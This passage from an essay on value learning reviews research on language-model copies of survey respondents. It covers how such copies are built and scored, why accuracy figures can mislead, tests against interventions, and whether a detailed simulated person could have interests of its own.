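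Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves can't provide the privileged standard of value that some people hope for. A person can still make mistakes about how to get what he already values, and can choose how much authority to give to what hypothetical selves would want. On this view, the squash player's own decision can be enough to settle whether he should become a monk.

Idealisation can still guide an assistant in many cases. Nearly any reasonable idealisation of the thirsty man would want him to avoid the bleach, and nearly any idealisation of the angry player would want him to stay away from his opponent. Yudkowsky's measure of distance also helps here, because both men would readily agree if someone explained the situation to them, though the player might need ten minutes to calm down first. Where reasonable idealisations disagree, as they do about the monastery, the assistant could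 help the player try a month of each life before he decides, though the order of the months might affect his choice.

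## Simulated people: language-model copies of survey respondents

A month in the monastery would change the squash player, so he couldn't then try the professional circuit as the man he was before. Copies of him would avoid this problem, because his assistant could ask one copy about the monastery and a fresh copy about the circuit. Researchers already build rough copies of people, mostly of survey respondents, and call them digital twins or generative agents. These copies are language models that answer questions as a particular person would, but they don't live through anything. Researchers can check the answers by asking the real people.

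### How to make a copy

The simplest method is to put a record of the person into the model's prompt. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, on topics from their childhoods to their views on policing. To question a copy, they gave a language model the whole transcript, told it to imitate that person, and added the question. Sometimes the transcript contains the answer, and sometimes the model has to infer it. For example, if someone says she is a full-time student but doesn't mention a job, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work.

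A language-model copy of a person can be built from a survey instead of an interview. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and other topics. They put the answers to all but 88 questions into the prompt and had the model predict the other 88. The same people answered those 88 questions again at least two weeks later.

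A third method trains the model on choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, created Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Each record contains the instructions, what the person saw and which keys she pressed, and the model was trained only to predict the key presses. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from the instructions and her earlier choices in the same session, so its predictions become more specific to her as the session goes on, although the model isn't a copy of any particular person.

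### Scoring a copy against its original

People don't always give the same answer twice. Park and colleagues used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and put them to their participants again after two weeks. The participants repeated 81.25 per cent of their answers, and the copies matched 68.85 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives what the paper calls normalized accuracy:

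68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Scaling the score in this way is reasonable, because no copy could predict the answers that people change at random. But a copy can score above 1. Suppose a participant's settled answer to a question is yes, but one time in ten she slips and says no. Her answers on two days will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time. A copy that always said yes would match her 90 per cent of the time and score 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10.

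A more serious problem is that even a copy that ignores the person scores highly. Park and colleagues have since revised their paper using Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and added simpler methods for comparison. The last column of the table rates each method on a scale where 0 per cent means doing no better than naming the most common answer and 100 per cent means matching people's own consistency.

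| Method | Accuracy | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Copy given only demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Copy given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Copy given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on participants' answers in the study | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
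| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Anyone could score 0.75 without knowing anything about Elena. Still, closing two thirds of the gap is among the strongest results of 2026. The smaller model did even better, but it was trained on answers from the same study.

Most of the benefit comes from a small part of the interview. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The full interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably had to rely on what people like Elena tend to say.

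The copies did much worse at predicting choices with money at stake. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies with the interview and survey answers were wrong by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, so the interview that helped predict Elena's survey answers didn't help predict her choices in the games. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

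For Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues report that simulated respondents matched people's answers with 71.72 per cent accuracy, while people matched their own earlier answers with 81.72 per cent accuracy when asked again. The ratio is 0.88, but random guessing scores 59.17 per cent, a ratio of 0.72. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full survey transcript with learned rules about which earlier answers matter for which questions. On a stricter measure that counts only exact matches, this raised accuracy from 0.573 to 0.623 in one round of questions and from 0.558 to 0.626 in another. Accuracy therefore depends on how the record is organised as well as how long it is.

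### How averages can hide individuals

Suppose Elena and her colleague Marcus each rate three things from 0 to 100, and a programmer takes a shortcut by giving both copies the average rating for each thing.

| | Elena | Marcus | Both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free holiday | 95 | 85 | 90 |
| Jazz | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Filling in tax forms | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The copies are wrong by 5, 10 and 5 points, so their accuracy is about 93 per cent. Their ratings also correlate strongly with each person's, because everyone prefers holidays to tax forms. But the copies are no use for deciding which of the two people should get a spare jazz ticket.

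Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested for this problem. They invited the Twin-2K-500 respondents to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from opinions on hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. They then gave the same questions to each person's copy and to copies with less information.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
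|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Here the correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, so correctly predicting that holidays are popular does not raise it. More than two hours of questions added almost nothing to accuracy. They helped more in ranking people, but the correlation was 0.197, which explains only about 4 per cent of the variation. The full copies' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were meant to represent.

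Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, looked for what the copies were missing. They divided each answer into four parts:

answer = average for this question + how high this person usually answers + this person's particular view of this question + noise

Someone may like jazz more than most people do but dislike coriander more than most, and these particular views make up the third part. Because the Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, Ahn and colleagues could separate stable differences from noise. Of the variation around each question's average, 6.4 per cent came from how high people usually answer, 54.8 per cent from their particular views and 38.8 per cent from noise. The copies captured about a third of the variation from how high people usually answer, but only a tenth of the variation from particular views. People's own earlier answers captured 58 per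 cent of the variation from particular views, so much more of it was predictable than the copies captured.

The copies contained some personal information. In the data from the 19 studies, they explained 4.44 per cent of the variation around the averages, and this share fell to almost nothing when Ahn and colleagues assigned each copy's answers to a different participant. But predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language models in all four datasets the researchers studied.

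In value learning, a person's "preferences" are close to her particular views. An assistant choosing Elena's dinner needs to know her view of coriander, and knowing that she tends to tick high numbers on surveys helps it little.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports an even weaker effect of personal details. The study used records from 208,021 people in behavioural experiments. Adding facts such as each person's age, education and questionnaire answers to the prompt made almost no difference to how well the models predicted individual choices. However, these descriptions were much less detailed than a two-hour interview.

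These results seem to conflict with the revised study by Park and colleagues, whose best copies agreed with their own person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic copy only 64 per cent. Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the other studies, which may explain part of the difference. The type of question probably matters too. Ahn and colleagues found that copies predicted much more of people's particular views when the questions were about support for policies than when they were about other things, and much of the General Social Survey is about attitudes. A transcript in which Elena complains about hospital funding is more useful for predicting her answer to a question on health spending than for predicting how she would divide ten dollars with a stranger.

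Predicting groups may not require personal records. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that had no interviews or individual records. On questions it hadn't seen, from familiar families of surveys, one would have to move about 4.5 per cent of its predicted answers to match each group's actual answers, compared with about 5.6 per cent when using the national figures. These predictions would be useful to a government planning a campaign, but Elena's assistant couldn't learn from them what she wants.

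### Matching answers and sharing a causal basis

Even a copy that gave all of Elena's answers might produce them in a different way. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist, makes this point about Centaur by comparing an analogue clock with a digital one. The two clocks can show the same time but work very differently inside.

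For people who weren't in its training data, Centaur's average score corresponds to giving a 64 per cent probability to the choice a person made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama before the extra training and 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur also predicted choices well in experiments that differed from its training data, such as a game about magic carpets after training on a version about spaceships, and a game with three options after training on similar games with two.

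Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits (people usually manage about seven) and that they could prompt it to respond in a millisecond. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with a command to answer J every time. Centaur still predicted people's actual choices, and did so better than the psychologists' models in all four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns and doesn't understand the instructions.

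That conclusion may be too strong. The altered transcripts still showed what the person had pressed so far, and anyone who saw her pressing other keys would sensibly ignore a command to expect only J. Stronger evidence comes from another of their tests, in which they deleted everything except the sequence of key presses and Centaur still beat the psychologists' models in two of the four experiments. It may have learned, for example, how often people repeat a key or switch. But its predictions were better with the original text, so it doesn't rely on these patterns alone.

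*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a general model of behaviour, not of cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think. Binz and colleagues can point out that Centaur's internal states predict people's brain activity better after the extra training than before. This is some evidence that Centaur and people share structure, though quite different mechanisms can carry the same information.

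For prediction, a copy doesn't need to work as Elena's brain does. On Guala's account, Tony had one preference with three causal bases, and a language model that reliably behaved in the same way might be a fourth. The mechanism still matters, because nobody can test a copy in every situation. If the copy and the person respond alike for the same reason, they will probably go on doing so when circumstances change; otherwise, agreement in the tested cases is weak evidence about the rest.

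### Elena's Saturdays

Suppose Elena turns down Saturday shifts because she looks after her father that day. Three language-model copies of her also turn them down. The first connects her refusal with her father, the second answers as a typical nurse of her age would, and the third repeats a line from her interview, "I don't do Saturdays". The table shows what would happen if a researcher changed the question.

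| Offer | Elena | Copy that uses her reason | Copy of a typical nurse | Copy that repeats her words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday shift, normal pay | No | No | No | No |
| The same, with a carer for her father | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same at triple pay, without a carer | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Any chance you could help us out on Saturday?" | No | No | Yes | No |

All three copies would get full marks on a survey that asked only about the ordinary shift. *A digital twin should make a risky claim* (De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model deserves to be called a digital twin only if testing it against interventions could show that it fails. The other rows are such tests, and researchers have tried versions of each.

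**New situations.** *HugAgent* (2025) tests whether models can predict how a person's views on healthcare, surveillance and housing would change with circumstances. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers interviewed 54 people. The best model predicted their current views correctly 77.56 per cent of the time, but their answers to new scenarios only 68.61 per cent of the time. When people were asked again after two weeks, they agreed with their earlier answers 85.66 per cent of the time. Giving GPT-4o part of the interview raised its accuracy on new scenarios from 39.83 to 63.11 per cent. Adding more of the interview didn't always help, and one model's accuracy fell from 61.79 to 58.96 per cent.

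On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49.36 per cent of the time about whether a new fact would change someone's view. When it predicted a change, it was right about the direction 88.89 per cent of the time. A copy of Elena with the same weakness would show that a carer made her more willing to work on Saturday, but not whether she would agree to. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but it is still useful to test newer models separately on whether a view changes and in which direction.

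**Changed incentives.** Toubia and colleagues asked people and their copies whether they would buy 40 products at randomly chosen prices. Like people, the copies bought less as prices rose, but they reacted oddly to free products. The economic games are a harder test because participants played for real money. In those games, the copies' choices tended to be closer than the participants' to whatever would earn the most.

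**Reworded questions.** Toubia and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the labels and order of multiple-choice options can change a language model's answer. If Elena's copy refuses the shift when "No" is option A but accepts it when "No" is option B, we can't learn anything about her from its answer. But people respond to wording too, so a faithful copy changes its answer when the original person would. In a well-known experiment, people take more risks when the same outcomes are described as losses rather than gains, and the Twin-2K-500 copies did too.

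**Known interventions.** Researchers can also change something for a random half of the participants, measure the effect, and check whether the copies show it too. The copies reproduced six of ten such effects that Toubia and colleagues found in people. In one failure, participants saw a high or a low number before guessing how many African countries were in the UN. The number influenced people's guesses, but 98.8 per cent of the copies gave the correct answer, 54. In another study, about 45 per cent of people, but only 4 per cent of the copies, refused a vaccine that was risky but less so than the disease.

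Success can be misleading too. In Peng and colleagues' study, the copies strongly preferred the default option in a famous published experiment but showed no such preference in a new one. The model had probably been trained on text about the famous experiment and reproduced its finding about people in general. A fair test therefore needs an intervention whose results can't have been in the model's training text.

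Park and colleagues' revised copies got the relative sizes of five experimental effects roughly right, with a correlation of 0.92, but the effects were typically about five times too large. If a new rota made Elena slightly happier, her copy might report a much larger increase in happiness.

### Finks, masks and mimics in a copy

Asking a copy a question doesn't affect the real person. Elena doesn't become irritated, start defending her last answer or form a new opinion because someone asked for one. A programmer can also ask the copy the same question in twenty ways, each time as if for the first time. Armstrong wanted to do this with the man pricing a violin but couldn't, because the man would remember the earlier questions. For this kind of fink, simulation improves on asking the real person.

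The improvement is incomplete because someone has to question Elena to make the copy. Talking about her life for two hours may lead her to settle on opinions she had never considered. Two weeks later, she may also remember her survey answers and repeat them to be consistent, which would raise the 79.5 per cent without making her preferences more stable. The copy's prompt may also make the imagined Elena form a view on the spot, which was a problem with Omar's imagined questions too.

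If a person hides something in an interview, a copy made from the transcript will hide it too. Suppose Elena would love to stop looking after her father but is ashamed to say so, both to the interviewer and on the survey. Her copy will sound devoted. The usual test compares the copy's answers with her survey answers, which hide the same wish, so this copy would score higher than one that somehow revealed what she wanted. Peng and colleagues found weaker correlations between copies' and people's answers on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and some signs that copies give the acceptable answer more often than people do.

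The copy may add masks of its own. The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues found that training language models to be helpful assistants made them worse at predicting human choices, with a larger drop in newer models. A model trained to reason well may find it hard to reproduce Elena's mistakes, even with examples of them in the prompt. Richer records don't seem to help with this. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, adding interviews and surveys reduced seven of the eight distortions measured, but not the tendency to choose like someone who only wants to maximise earnings.

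Language-model copies can also reproduce mimics, which are behaviors that look like preferences but aren't. If Elena left a pre-ticked box unchanged on her pension form, a copy with access to the form may represent her as a keen saver. A model trained on Adam's purchases would keep ordering saucepans whether or not he wanted them. More data of the same kind would make the copy more confident without correcting the error.

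A copy can also be a mimic by describing itself as Elena would without choosing as she would. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that giving models a persona changed how they described themselves but did not produce a matching change in what they did in separate sessions. A copy might call itself cautious on a questionnaire and then accept a reckless bet. Anyone who wants to know about Elena's choices should therefore test the copy on choices.

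Finally, the prompt can introduce changes nobody intended. Toubia and colleagues mention a problem that arises when a prompt varies one thing and leaves others unspecified. If the programmer asks whether Elena would buy a coffee for $9, the model may assume that she is at an airport or that the coffee is unusually good. The programmer wanted to know what would happen if only the price changed:

P(buys | do(price = $9))

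The model may instead have estimated how often people buy when they come across a $9 coffee:

P(buys | price = $9)

So a simulation can end up as the same conditional prediction it was supposed to improve on. Adding the other facts to the prompt helps, but it isn't possible to include them all.

Adding detail may also skew the answers politically. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that richer descriptions of people made simulated answers more progressive. Park and colleagues found almost no political lean in their revised copies, with or without the interviews, so the effect seems to depend on the model or on where the descriptions come from.

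### Could a copy have interests of its own?

Suppose researchers fixed all these problems and built a copy that matched Elena in every situation, including her private thoughts and feelings. To predict whether she would put her father in a care home, they run the copy through the decision a thousand times. If it feels something like her guilt each time, they may have caused a great deal of suffering to predict one decision. Deleting the copy may also be wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

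The objection is strongest for people who share Schwitzgebel's view that desires are dispositions that even an alien could have. On that view, a complete enough copy of Elena would want what she wants, and it would be odd to care about her wishes but not the copy's. Someone who thinks feelings require a living brain can reject this conclusion, but they would need to be fairly sure they are right before running the copy a thousand times.

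The usual reply is that prediction doesn't require anything so exact. A note saying "no Saturdays unless someone is with her father" predicts Elena's answer to many offers, and nobody thinks the note has interests. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation", and Ahn and colleagues found that copies missed about nine tenths of people's particular views. They also tried ridge regression, a simple statistical method that predicts an answer by adding up weighted facts about the person. It explained 15.35 per cent of the variation around the averages in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.28 per cent for the language model. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions. Still, the better predictor was a weighted sum, which hardly anyone would say has interests.

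This reply shows that present copies needn't have Elena's interests, but the language model underneath could still have interests of its own, however well or badly it imitates her. The reply also becomes weaker as the questions become harder. A short note is enough to predict whether Elena will work this Saturday, but predicting who the squash player would become after a year in a monastery might require a model that changes as he would, with much of his inner life. Designers could reduce the risk by using the least detailed predictor that is accurate enough, though nobody knows how much detail it takes for a copy to have interests.
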